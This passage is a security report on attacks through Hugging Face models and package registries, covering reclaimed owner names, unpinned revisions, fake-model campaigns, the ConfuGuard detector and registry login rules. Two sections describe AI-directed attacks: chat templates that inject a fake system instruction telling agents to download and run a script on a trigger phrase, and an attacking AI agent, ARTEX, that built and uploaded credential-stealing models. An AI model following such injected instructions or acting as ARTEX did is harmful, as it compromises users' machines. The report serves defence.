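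Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two large cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models that Google had marked as ready to use although their owners' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names, uploaded a replacement model with hidden code and had Vertex AI run it. The code gave them access to the container, an isolated part of a server, running the model. They repeated this on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gained the permissions of the service that ran the model.

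Both tests used the researchers' own deployments, so they show that the attack works but not that anyone has been harmed by it. The container on Vertex AI also had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, which would have reduced the damage. Still, a real attack could reach users who chose a model from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue and might never have visited Hugging Face.

Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, also listed several models whose names an attacker could have reclaimed.

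Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub and found thousands of projects that loaded models under reusable names. They don't say how many projects they checked, so the share affected is unknown. For a sense of scale, *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) identified 12,180 GitHub repositories whose code refers to at least one of 3,988 language models on Hugging Face. That study excluded names that no longer led to a model, including some that an attacker may be able to claim.

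### What the companies changed

Google made the clearest change. Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the flaw in February 2025, it has scanned its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared, and it blocks users from deploying them. The scan might still miss a model if an attacker registers the missing owner's name first, because the owner would exist again, but the attacker would have less than a day to do so.

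Saraf and Balassiano also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they don't describe a fix by either company. In September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed.

Hugging Face had known about the weakness for about two years by then. In 2023, the security company Legit Security took over sberbank-ai, the old name of an organisation that had become ai-forever. Its models had more than 250,000 downloads, according to Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*. The Information reported that Hugging Face said it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models but had missed sberbank-ai. Hugging Face then added the name to a blocklist by hand.

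Legit Security asked for a more general rule for retiring names, like the one GitHub uses. Hugging Face disagreed and kept its manual list, according to Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023).

It is hard to see why. Permanently retiring the name of every deleted account that had published a model would stop the attack and inconvenience few honest people, because newcomers can pick another name. If Hugging Face wants to release unused names, it could retire only those whose models ever passed a low download threshold. Inflated download counts would do little harm here, since faking them could only make the hub retire more names.

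### Silent replacement behind an unpinned name

Even if the right owner keeps the name, the files behind it can change. By default, the transformers library requests the newest version. An attacker who steals the owner's password or publishing key can upload a malicious version, and every project that loads the model by name alone will get it the next time it checks the hub. The owner could also upload one deliberately.

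In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel measured how many projects are exposed to this. They selected the 1,668 repositories that use the Transformers library from the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. They used a program that reads code without running it to check how each repository loads models, datasets and other files from Hugging Face.

A request counted as safe only if it included a commit hash. Many requests specified no version, and others specified a branch such as "main" or a tag such as "v1.0.0". The owner can later point a branch or tag at different files, even though it looks like a fixed version.

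| Rating | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
| Partially safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

Almost none of the repositories Hinds and Kammel studied pin their models. They report that 99% have the unsafe pattern, but their counts work out to 97.0%, or 99.9% including the partially safe ones.

The survey measures exposure to an attack, not how often attacks happen. It also treats all unpinned requests alike, although a company that loads its own model runs less risk than one that loads a stranger's. Popular open-source projects include many tutorials and research experiments, so companies may pin more often in the systems they sell. Unpinned requests in tutorials still matter, though, because people copy code from them.

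### What pinning does and where it fails

Pinning takes one extra setting in the code, `revision`, which holds the commit hash. The hash is calculated from the repository's contents and history, so any change to a file produces a different hash. An attacker who takes over a name can't, in practice, make different files that match the old hash.

| Attack | What happens if the developer pins | A better defence |
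|---|---|---|
| Look-alike owner | The code keeps loading the attacker's version | Copying the full name from the real developer's own website |
| AI Model Confusion | Developers have no reason to pin what they think is a local folder | "./" at the start of the path, or local files only |
| Reused owner name | The request fails or returns the original files | A private copy, which also keeps the project running |
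| Silent replacement | The project keeps the version it had | None needed, if that version was clean |

Someone who adds a hash after an attacker has replaced the files will keep loading the malicious ones, even if the owner later cleans up the repository.

Pinning also stops good updates. If the owner fixes a security flaw in the model's Python files, pinned projects keep the flawed version until someone changes the hash. Few developers pin, probably in part because it blocks such fixes, the library works without it, and most examples leave it out.

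For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then copying it to storage that the company controls, so the project no longer depends on what happens to the model's name. They also suggest searching code for every model name, including those in comments and default settings. Hinds and Kammel have added a check to Bandit, a free tool that looks for security mistakes in Python code, so developers can find most unpinned requests automatically.

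### ConfuGuard

Neither pinning nor naming rules can stop a look-alike owner, so a hub needs a way to find the fakes among the legitimate copies. The most developed attempt is ConfuGuard, which researchers at Purdue University built with the security company Socket. It covers npm, PyPI, RubyGems, Maven (for Java), Go's package system and Hugging Face.

ConfuGuard first makes a list of trusted items, using popularity as a stand-in for trust. A model on Hugging Face needs 1,000 downloads to make the list, while an npm or PyPI package needs 5,000 a week. ConfuGuard then compares less popular names with those on the list. It measures edit distance and also compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for related names. Embeddings let it connect facebook-llama with meta-llama, which are many edits apart.

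For Hugging Face, it compares owner names and model names separately, since otherwise all models from the same owner would look suspiciously alike. It ignores cases where both parts have changed, because the developers thought these were unlikely to confuse anyone and had seen no such attacks.

Finding similar names is easier than telling which ones are malicious. ConfuGuard's search found 99% of 1,239 known attacks, as well as fake organisations that Protect AI had reported on Hugging Face. But most similar names are harmless, so ConfuGuard also runs 14 checks on each suspicious item's metadata (the information published alongside the files) and adds up the results to get a risk score. A language model does the checks that require reading a description or knowing a publisher's reputation.

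| What the checks examine | Individual checks |
|---|---|
| The name | Is it clearly a brand of its own? Does its length differ by more than 30%? |
| The relationship to the original | Does it have a different purpose? Is it an open copy, a test, a relocated project or a known mirror? |
| The publisher | Does it share a maintainer with the original? Is the maintainer well known? Is the organisation on an approved list? |
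| Signs of care | Does it get regular updates? Does it have a licence and contact details? Is there a clear description? |
| Intent | Does it closely imitate the original's description or contain anything obviously suspicious? |

Jiang, Çakar and colleagues report that these checks cut the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. The improvement is real, but the two rates are calculated differently. In a sample of 601 suspiciously named packages, 77% turned out to be harmless. The 13% is 72 wrongly flagged packages divided by 543, a total that seems to include some real threats. ConfuGuard wrongly flagged 15.6% of the 463 harmless packages in the test.

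In that sample, ConfuGuard still flagged 72 harmless packages and 80 threats, so about 47% of its alerts were false, a figure directly comparable to the 77%. It also missed 56 of the 136 threats (41%). The researchers believed all 56 were stealthy, meaning that they had misleading names but didn't contain malware yet.

Stealthy threats are worth looking for because in 32 of 240 earlier attacks on npm (13.3%), the attacker added the malware at least five days after publishing the package. But it is very hard to prove that a harmless package will turn malicious, which made ConfuGuard's results in daily use difficult to interpret.

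Socket used ConfuGuard for three months while the researchers were still improving it. Its analysts reviewed 1,561 alerts and confirmed 301 as threats, of which 63 were malware and 230 were stealthy. They labelled the other 1,260, or 81%, as false positives. According to the paper, many of these were possible stealthy threats that analysts couldn't confirm, so the true share of false alarms is lower by an unknown amount. Another 37,266 alerts were still waiting for review.

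False alarms take up analysts' time and can also harm the owners of legitimate packages. One of Socket's customers complained that a warning about its package had damaged its reputation, so Socket added its customers to the approved list. However, the list would then also hide a real attack if someone took over a customer's account.

The paper doesn't say how many of the 301 confirmed threats were on Hugging Face. Its example is the account TheBlock, which it calls suspicious without reporting any malware there.

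Two of ConfuGuard's checks may also conflict on a model hub, because one can treat a near-identical description as a sign of an honest copy and the other as a sign of deliberate imitation. This may matter little for packages, but many honest conversions on Hugging Face repeat the original's description almost word for word, and a careful faker would do the same.

Faked downloads are a bigger problem, as they were for SpellBound, the tool that warns about mistyped package names. A model that passes 1,000 downloads joins the trusted list itself, and ConfuGuard then compares it only with models that have at least ten times as many. At the rate the fake OpenAI model gained downloads, it would have passed 1,000 in under five minutes. With its final count of 244,000, ConfuGuard would not have compared it with any model that had fewer than 2.4 million. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues acknowledge that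 attackers can inflate these figures, and they remove an item from the trusted list if an analyst finds it suspicious, but someone must first notice it by other means.

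## What have attackers achieved with fake models so far?

Attackers have gotten a fake OpenAI model to first place on Hugging Face's trending list, and other attackers have earned about $5,000 from fake versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. Almost nothing is known about how many people these attacks harmed. The most direct evidence of victims from any of them is nine machines that mined cryptocurrency for about six minutes.

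### The fake OpenAI model

In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS published a repository with the same name as Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the repository on 7 May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains how the attack worked.

1. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card, the description on a model's page, almost word for word. The copy even linked to OpenAI's real documentation.
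2. The attacker changed the instructions, which now told users to download the whole repository and run a script.
3. The script printed fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary program for loading a model. In the background, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it.
4. On Windows, the command installed malware that collected saved passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error.

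Users ran the script themselves, so leaving trust_remote_code off or accepting only safetensors files would not have protected them. The attacker could also change the command at any time without editing the repository.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

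### Which figures were fake

HiddenLayer's researchers sorted the usernames of the 667 accounts behind the likes and found that nearly all of them followed one of two patterns.

| Username pattern | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First name, last name and three digits | 504 | 75.6% |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 | 22.9% |
| Anything else | 10 | 1.5% |

HiddenLayer didn't publish the same breakdown for a legitimate model, so it is unclear how common these username patterns are among ordinary users. But even if nine in ten Hugging Face accounts had such names, 667 likes from ordinary users would include about 600 of them, give or take 8, rather than the 657 observed. Most of the likes therefore very likely came from automated accounts, although usernames alone can't prove this for any single account.

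There is no similar evidence that the downloads were faked. HiddenLayer did not publish request logs, so its conclusion rests on the size of the count, how fast it grew and the suspicious likes that accompanied it. The inference is reasonable, because someone who fakes likes would probably fake downloads too, and one ordinary computer could have produced the whole count. But a model in first place also attracts real users and security scanners, and only Hugging Face could determine how many of the 244,000 requests came from them.

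The idea that the likes put the model in first place is also an inference. It would fit a trending list based on the past week's likes, but HiddenLayer did not test it.

### Six earlier repositories

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another account, anthfu. On 24 April, anthfu had uploaded six repositories named after popular models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two versions of Qwen3.6. They contained a script nearly identical to the one in the fake OpenAI model, and it fetched its command from the same address. The same attacker was therefore probably behind anthfu and the fake OpenAI model.

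HiddenLayer doesn't give download counts for these six or say when they were removed. They were uploaded 13 days before HiddenLayer found the fake OpenAI model, and there is no sign that anyone reported them publicly in the meantime. The fake OpenAI model's first place in trending may have brought the attacker more victims, but it also made the model visible to every security researcher who looks at that page. An attacker who wants a model to stay online for weeks may do better with modest popularity figures.

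HiddenLayer also sees a possible connection to an attack on npm. A server used in the Hugging Face attack had delivered different malware in April, and that malware contacted an address known from an npm typosquatting campaign. Attackers rent and sell servers, so this overlap doesn't establish that one group ran both campaigns.

### The fake Qwen2 models

The clearest evidence of real victims comes from a campaign that began in September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts.

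The attacker presented the fake models as small Qwen2 models for testing. They targeted people who run models on their own servers with graphics cards, using Xinference and GPUStack. If a user had turned on trust_remote_code, the attacker's Python code ran before any model loaded. The code installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

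The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, although it contained no model. Hugging Face counts requests for small files such as config.json as downloads, so a repository can collect them without a model. This one accounted for almost nine in ten of the campaign's downloads, which totalled a little over 32,000. The other 30 repositories averaged about 120 each.

Antipov doesn't say whether the attacker inflated the count of 28,412. The attacker may have, since it is so much higher than the other counts. Or a few servers may have requested the repository again each time they restarted, which an automated system could easily do when a model never loads properly.

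Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. This is much better evidence of harm than a download count, because somebody's machines had to do the mining, but it doesn't show how many machines there were. If a server earned $5 a day, 100 servers would produce $5,000 in ten days, and 1,000 servers would produce it in one day. Some of the money may also have come from machines that the attacker reached in other ways.

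The researchers saw nine machines start mining at the same moment, apparently all in one cluster, so there was probably only one victim. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

Pluto Security found the first wave of repositories only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope then removed the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of its container and take over the whole server. At the end of October, a copy of the most popular fake was still online under another account.

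### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

Researchers found these attacks one at a time, so they give little idea of how common malicious models are. A better idea comes from the security project Malspark, which scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, all containing GGUF files. Of the repositories scanned, 226,310 held GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

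| Base | Repositories | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public model repositories | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1.5 per million, or one in 655,000 |
| Repositories with GGUF files | 226,310 | 5 | 22 per million, or one in 45,000 |

The GGUF rate is more useful for people who run models on their own computers, because they download GGUF files. Including millions of repositories in other formats makes the danger look 14 times smaller.

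Both figures count repositories instead of victims, so neither is a compromise rate. They also don't give the risk of an average download, since people don't choose models at random. All five repositories advertised "uncensored" models or similar variants, whose makers have removed the training that causes a model to refuse some requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. If the number was about the same in November, and the malicious models carried the same labels, roughly one in 1,300 models with those labels was malicious. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that the risk was concentrated among people looking for such models.

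### How the five models worked

Both attackers used the chat template, a small program that is stored with a model and turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Their GGUF files hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer, in a part that the usual software ignores, so the models worked normally. The template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. Running that command unpacked and started the trojan. Loading the models alone did no harm, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

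Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and added the malicious instruction only on 26 November, so a check at upload would have found nothing wrong.

The other account, timdedid, published three models aimed at AI agents. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script, intended for any agent that could run commands. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so what it did is unknown.

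The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives 1,488 and 458 for Mir2k's two models and 482 for the other three together. Düzgün calls these downloads "2400+ Victims" in the headline but acknowledges in the article that a download count is not a count of people, as KIberblick also points out.

Even downloads by real people were often harmless. People who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction that would start it, and later downloaders still had to run the command. timdedid's models, which were downloaded 482 times, were dangerous only to people who used them with an agent. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

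None of the reports on these five models mentions fake likes or downloads. Most models on the hub get very few downloads, so 1,488 in about five days is a lot for a new account. Mir2k may have inflated the count, but demand for uncensored models could also explain it.

### What the scan could not see

The scan covered a single day, so it missed every malicious model that Hugging Face had already removed. This matters a lot if malicious models usually stay online only briefly. For example, if attackers uploaded 300 a month and the hub removed each one after 18 hours, an average of only 7.5 would be online at any moment (300 × 0.75 ÷ 30). A one-day scan would then miss nearly all of the month's attacks.

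Düzgün's methods also test only for malicious instructions in chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files. A clean result is little evidence that a model's Python files are free of malware like that in the Qwen2 campaign. These methods would also miss false facts edited into a model's weights, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration.

For attacks that had not started yet, Mir2k had created twelve empty repositories named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B. A scanner finds nothing in an empty repository, but an attacker can have the page ready when the real model is released and people search for its name.

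Malicious files also spread beyond the hub. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found an identical copy of one file on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. The download figures are therefore incomplete, and there were at least five malicious model repositories on Hugging Face that day.

### An AI agent's uploads

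One attack began and ended two days before the scan. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog, which concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malicious models. The agent, ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

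On 24 November, the agent published a fake version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that stole passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded it with trust_remote_code on. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's OpenAI key and database password to a repository on Hugging Face. Five hours later, the agent published a second fake. It was named after a Mistral model, contained no weights, and triggered no warning from the hub.

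Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day. Only two were fake models meant for victims. Nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data, so even a count of malicious repositories can exaggerate the size of an attack.

The malware sent the data it collected to Hugging Face, so JFrog could look for victims directly, which is rarely possible. JFrog found no data from anyone except the agent. The attack achieved nothing, but the agent revised its approach within hours, which shows that a new attempt may need little human work. Neither of the agent's models relied on fake popularity.

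### Thousands of fake game cheats

A much larger campaign used Hugging Face without offering working AI models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces advertising game cheats and bots. Spaces are pages that normally host AI demonstrations but can also show an ordinary web page. These Spaces linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories, which led visitors to malware that stole browser passwords and game accounts.

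The accounts behind the GitHub repositories gave each other about 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 per repository. That is about 9% as many as He and colleagues attributed to fake star campaigns on GitHub over five and a half years. Almost all of the accounts were registered only in mid-November. A visitor would have seen a project with 200 stars and might not have noticed that it was a few days old.

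On Hugging Face, the attackers used 175 older accounts, most of them from 2025, with about 20 Spaces each. JFrog thinks they had hijacked some of these accounts, in which case the accounts' age would have falsely reassured visitors who checked it. The attackers also put a badge on the final download page claiming that 72 antivirus programs had found nothing, with no scan report to support the claim.

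Visitors infected their computers only if they ran the installer or pasted a command into Windows. JFrog has no victim count, and the figure of more than 5,000 in the headline refers to pages and repositories. The same accounts also held 201 model repositories, but some were empty and others contained the same advertisements.

In early 2025, Unit 42 found that malware called Blitz was spreading through game cheats while its developer used Hugging Face Spaces to store files and control infected machines. The hub gave the attacker free storage on a respectable web address. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) describes a similar use, in which fake security apps installed Android malware stored on the hub. Victims of such attacks may never look at a Hugging Face page, so likes and downloads make no difference to them.

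### Attacks that needed no fake popularity

An attacker may need only a name that people are searching for. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (Peles, 2024) describes a fake DeepSeek-R2 that carried a cryptocurrency miner. (The page's date of July 2024 must be wrong, because it mentions DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.) People were waiting for DeepSeek-R2 at the time, and there was no official repository to compare the fake with. One warning sign was the format, since DeepSeek publishes its models as safetensors and this one used PyTorch's older format.

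In March 2026, another fake Qwen2 model collected 108 downloads in three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the model had no weights, only a small pickle file that gave an outsider control of any machine that opened it. The account's name included the words "Testing Space", so it may have belonged to a security tester. The download count shows no sign that anyone tried to make the model look popular, and some of the downloads probably came from scanners.

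Older cases look similar. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* warned early on about models used to attack the people who load them. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the security company ReversingLabs later found two models that used pickle files to give an attacker remote control. Such reports describe what the files do but rarely how people found the models, so it is hard to tell whether the models had any users or what attracted them.

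### How many victims there were

| Attack | What probably attracted people | Evidence of fake popularity | Counted downloads | Documented victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI model | OpenAI's model name and description, and first place in trending | Strong for likes, indirect for downloads | About 244,000 | None |
| Fake Qwen2 models | A familiar model name | None reported | Over 32,000 | Nine machines, and about $5,000 in income from an unknown number |
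| Five GGUF models | The promise of an uncensored model | None reported | 2,428 | None |
| ARTEX agent's models | Llama and Mistral names | None reported | Not reported | None except the agent |
| Game-cheat pages | Free cheats, made more credible by GitHub stars | Strong for stars | Not reported | None |
| Fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 | A familiar model name | None reported | 108 | None |

The table doesn't show that more downloads mean more victims. The fake OpenAI model had more than seven times as many downloads as the Qwen2 campaign, but only the Qwen2 campaign left evidence of machines working for the attacker. This is partly because mining leaves traces that outsiders can observe, while stolen passwords are sent to the attacker's server without outsiders noticing. The fake OpenAI model may well have had victims nobody has counted.

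Almost every case involves a misleading name, but only one has strong evidence of fake popularity on the hub. That case has no documented victims, so it doesn't show whether first place in trending persuaded anyone to run the script. Better evidence that fake figures can bring in real users comes from ClawHub, where researchers inflated the counts for their own skills and then watched people install them.

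A download of the fake OpenAI model led to harm only if it came from a real person who used Windows and ran the script. The malware also checked for signs that it was running on a researcher's test machine. Nobody knows how many people each of these conditions excluded, so any estimate of the number harmed depends heavily on guesses. If half of the real people used Windows and one in five of those ran the script, one in ten of the real people who downloaded the model would have run it on Windows.

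| Downloads from separate people | People | Compromised machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 244 | 24 |
| 1% | 2,440 | 244 |
| 10% | 24,400 | 2,440 |

Download counts can also understate the number of victims. A company may download a model once and copy it to a hundred machines, and a file may spread through another service, as one did through Ollama. A compromised server can hold access keys belonging to many people. This undercounting is probably smaller than the overcounting when the figure is as inflated as 244,000 seems to be, but it could matter for a model with only a few hundred downloads.

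Hugging Face could narrow the estimate of how many victims the fake OpenAI model had by counting the separate IP addresses that downloaded its script. A victim had to download the script, while someone inflating the download count only needed to request a small file such as config.json. The number of addresses would therefore be a rough upper limit on the number of victims. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published that number.

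## Did stronger login and publishing rules reduce hijacked packages?

Nobody knows whether these rules reduced hijackings, because no registry seems to have published the number of account takeovers before and after a rule. Each rule makes at least one kind of takeover harder. But hijacks of popular packages became more frequent in 2026, and in several of the largest, attackers published through the project's own build system. Some of the newest rules rely on that system being trustworthy.

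### Why a takeover defeats every trust signal

In an account takeover, an attacker gains control of a genuine publisher's account or publishing key. The malicious version then appears under the right name, with a real history and real downloads, so the attacker doesn't have to fake any of these. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* adds that the attacker inherits the package's place in every project that depends on it. Axios, an npm package averaging 108.4 million downloads a week, was one of the victims in 2026.

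Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked packages made up only 7% of these but accounted for more than 99% of the "download exposure", according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*.

This doesn't mean that hijacks did 99% of the harm, because the download figures were monthly snapshots and most downloads of a hijacked package are of clean versions. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, a hijacked Python package for connecting to AI models, were downloaded about 119,000 times, less than 1% of the package's usual weekly total. If the figures overstate the hijacked packages' exposure a hundredfold, hijacks and fakes may have reached about the same number of machines. Even then, the average hijacked package would have reached about 13 times as many machines as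 the average fake, because there were 13 times as many fakes.

### How attackers get in

The oldest way to hijack a package is through a reused password. Kaplan and Qian recount that in July 2018 an attacker stole the npm login of a developer of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. The package's maintainers later said that the developer had used the same password on other sites.

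An attacker can also take over an account through an expired email domain. If a developer stops paying for the domain behind their email address, anyone can buy it, request a password reset from the registry and receive the reset email. This happened to the PyPI package ctx in 2022, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*.

Phishing can work even against people with two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app. In July 2025, PyPI maintainers received emails linking to an address that had a j where PyPI's has an i. The site passed everything through to the real PyPI, so visitors saw genuine pages (PyPI, 2025). Four maintainers logged in through the fake site, according to Hopper (2026). The attacker used their codes before the codes expired, created publishing keys and uploaded two malicious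 versions of the package num2words.

A passkey or a hardware security key would have prevented this, because it checks the site's address and won't respond to a lookalike.

An attacker with a stolen publishing key doesn't need to log in. Publishing keys, also called tokens, let automated programs publish without a person present, so the registry can't ask for a second factor each time. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically. Akamai reports that the group used a GitHub key stolen three weeks earlier. The attack exposed other projects' keys, and malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, a telephony package, appeared on PyPI on 24 and 27 March. Datadog Security Labs stresses that these were the real projects, not lookalikes.

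PyPI had required two-factor login for more than two years by then. The rule made no difference, because the attackers never logged in.

### The rules and how many publishers they cover

| Defence | Start | Route it blocks | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required two-factor login | npm and RubyGems: owners of the most popular packages, 2022. PyPI: everyone who publishes, January 2024 | Reused passwords and some phishing | PyPI: more than 140,000 users by August 2024 |
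| Expired-domain checks | PyPI: June 2025 | Password resets through a bought domain | More than 1,800 addresses unverified by August 2025 |
| Trusted publishing | PyPI: April 2023. npm: 2025 | Theft of stored keys | PyPI: more than 50,000 projects and 20% of uploads in 2025 |
| Signed build records | PyPI: November 2024 | None directly, but a missing record can expose an unusual release | PyPI: 17% of uploads in 2025 |
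| Limits on long-lived keys | npm: October 2025 | Use of old stolen keys | Applies to all new keys that can publish |
| Approval of each release | npm: May 2026 | Publishing by a hijacked build system | Optional, with no published figure |

PyPI first announced a two-factor authentication requirement for projects in the top 1% by downloads, and nearly 2,000 maintainers opted in within days, according to Lorenc. On 1 January 2024, PyPI announced that it now required a second factor from everyone who uploads files or manages a project.

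By August 2024, 140,000 of PyPI's roughly 850,000 users, or about 16%, had set up a second factor. The other accounts can't publish without one, but a thief with an old password could try to add their own. Presumably for this reason, PyPI also invalidated the email addresses of accounts that had not finished the setup, which PyPI (2024) describes as a way to reduce takeovers.

The type of second factor matters too. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 52% of its active users had a phishing-resistant one by the end of 2025. PyPI now also asks people who use phone codes to confirm some logins by email. That would have hindered the July 2025 attack, unless the attacker could read the victim's email or trick the victim into confirming.

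npm and RubyGems began with popular packages. In 2022, npm required a second factor from owners of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents, and RubyGems set its threshold at 180 million total downloads.

### Checking for expired domains

PyPI's method relies on the delay between a domain's expiry and its release to new buyers. *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes three typical stages: up to 45 days in which the owner can renew normally, 30 days in which renewal costs extra, and 5 days before the domain becomes available. When a domain reaches the second stage, PyPI stops treating email addresses at that domain as verified and won't send password resets to them. The last two stages total 35 days, so even a check every 30 days should catch a domain before anyone else can buy it.

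PyPI doesn't detect when a domain changes hands without expiring. It assumes such a transfer is legitimate, but a developer might sell an old domain and forget that a PyPI account still depends on it.

The 1,800 addresses were opportunities for attack that PyPI removed, but few would have led to one. About 1,500 seem to have come from the first sweep, which covered years of expired domains. PyPI knows of at least one attack of this kind on its registry, in 2022. With so few known cases before the check began, a few years without an attack would be very weak evidence that it worked. But the check adds almost no work for honest publishers, so it is worth having anyway.

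### Trusted publishing and signed build records

Trusted publishing replaces stored keys with short-lived ones that a registry issues to a known build system. PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023) announced it, and PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains how the registry issues these keys.

1. A project's owner tells PyPI which build workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a series of automated steps that a service such as GitHub Actions runs.
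2. When the workflow runs, the service gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. PyPI checks the signature and looks for projects that have approved this workflow.
4. PyPI issues a publishing key that works for 15 minutes and only for those projects.

With a trusted publisher, nobody has to store a permanent key, so malware that searches a developer's laptop won't find one. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) counted 19,578 projects with a trusted publisher in November 2024, of which 15,693 had used it. By the end of 2025, the number of projects with a trusted publisher had more than doubled.

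A project can set up trusted publishing and still keep its old keys. npm continues to accept releases published by other methods, so the owner has to turn those methods off to get the full benefit. The number of projects with trusted publishing therefore overstates how many are protected from stolen keys.

A signed build record, also called an attestation or provenance, shows which repository and workflow produced a package. PyPI began accepting these records in November 2024, and Sigstore, the project behind the signing system, reported that just over 5% of the 360 most popular packages had them early on. In 2025, 17% of uploads included them. The share of uploads is a poor measure of protection because it counts every upload equally, regardless of how many people use the package.

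If LiteLLM had always published with build records, a malicious version uploaded with a stolen key would probably have lacked one, so an installer could have refused it. But the record helps only if somebody checks it, and it can't reveal malware published through the approved workflow.

### Shai-Hulud and npm's limits on keys

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it reached hundreds of npm packages in September 2025.

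1. A developer installed an infected package, which ran a script.
2. The script searched the machine for publishing keys and other secrets.
3. If it found an npm key, it published infected versions of the packages that this key controlled.
4. Other developers installed those packages, and the process repeated.

GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. PyPI said at the time that the worm had not exploited its registry (PyPI, 2025). This is weak evidence that PyPI's stricter login rule worked, since the worm was built to spread through npm.

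npm then restricted its keys. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) explains that from mid-October, new keys that can publish expire after seven days by default, down from 30, and after 90 days at most. Previously there was no maximum. In December, npm revoked all of its older "classic" keys, which never expired.

Suppose a developer creates one key a year and leaves it on a laptop. Under the old system, malware would find a working key whenever it reached the laptop. With a seven-day limit, malware arriving on a random day has about a 2% chance (7 days out of 365) of finding a working key. With a 90-day limit, the chance is about 25%. A developer who renews the key every week gets no protection from the limit, because a worm can use a key within seconds of finding it.

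The Trivy attack shows how much the choice of limit can matter. The attackers used a GitHub key three weeks after stealing it, so a seven-day limit would have made it worthless and a 90-day limit would not necessarily have helped. (npm's limits don't apply to GitHub keys.)

OffSeq's *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* describes a larger gap, which is that two-factor approval of each release is optional on npm and developers can create 90-day keys that bypass it. These keys are almost as useful to a thief as the classic keys were. Removing the bypass, as the article recommends, would be safer, but projects whose build systems can't use trusted publishing would need another way to publish automatically.

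### Is there any before-and-after evidence?

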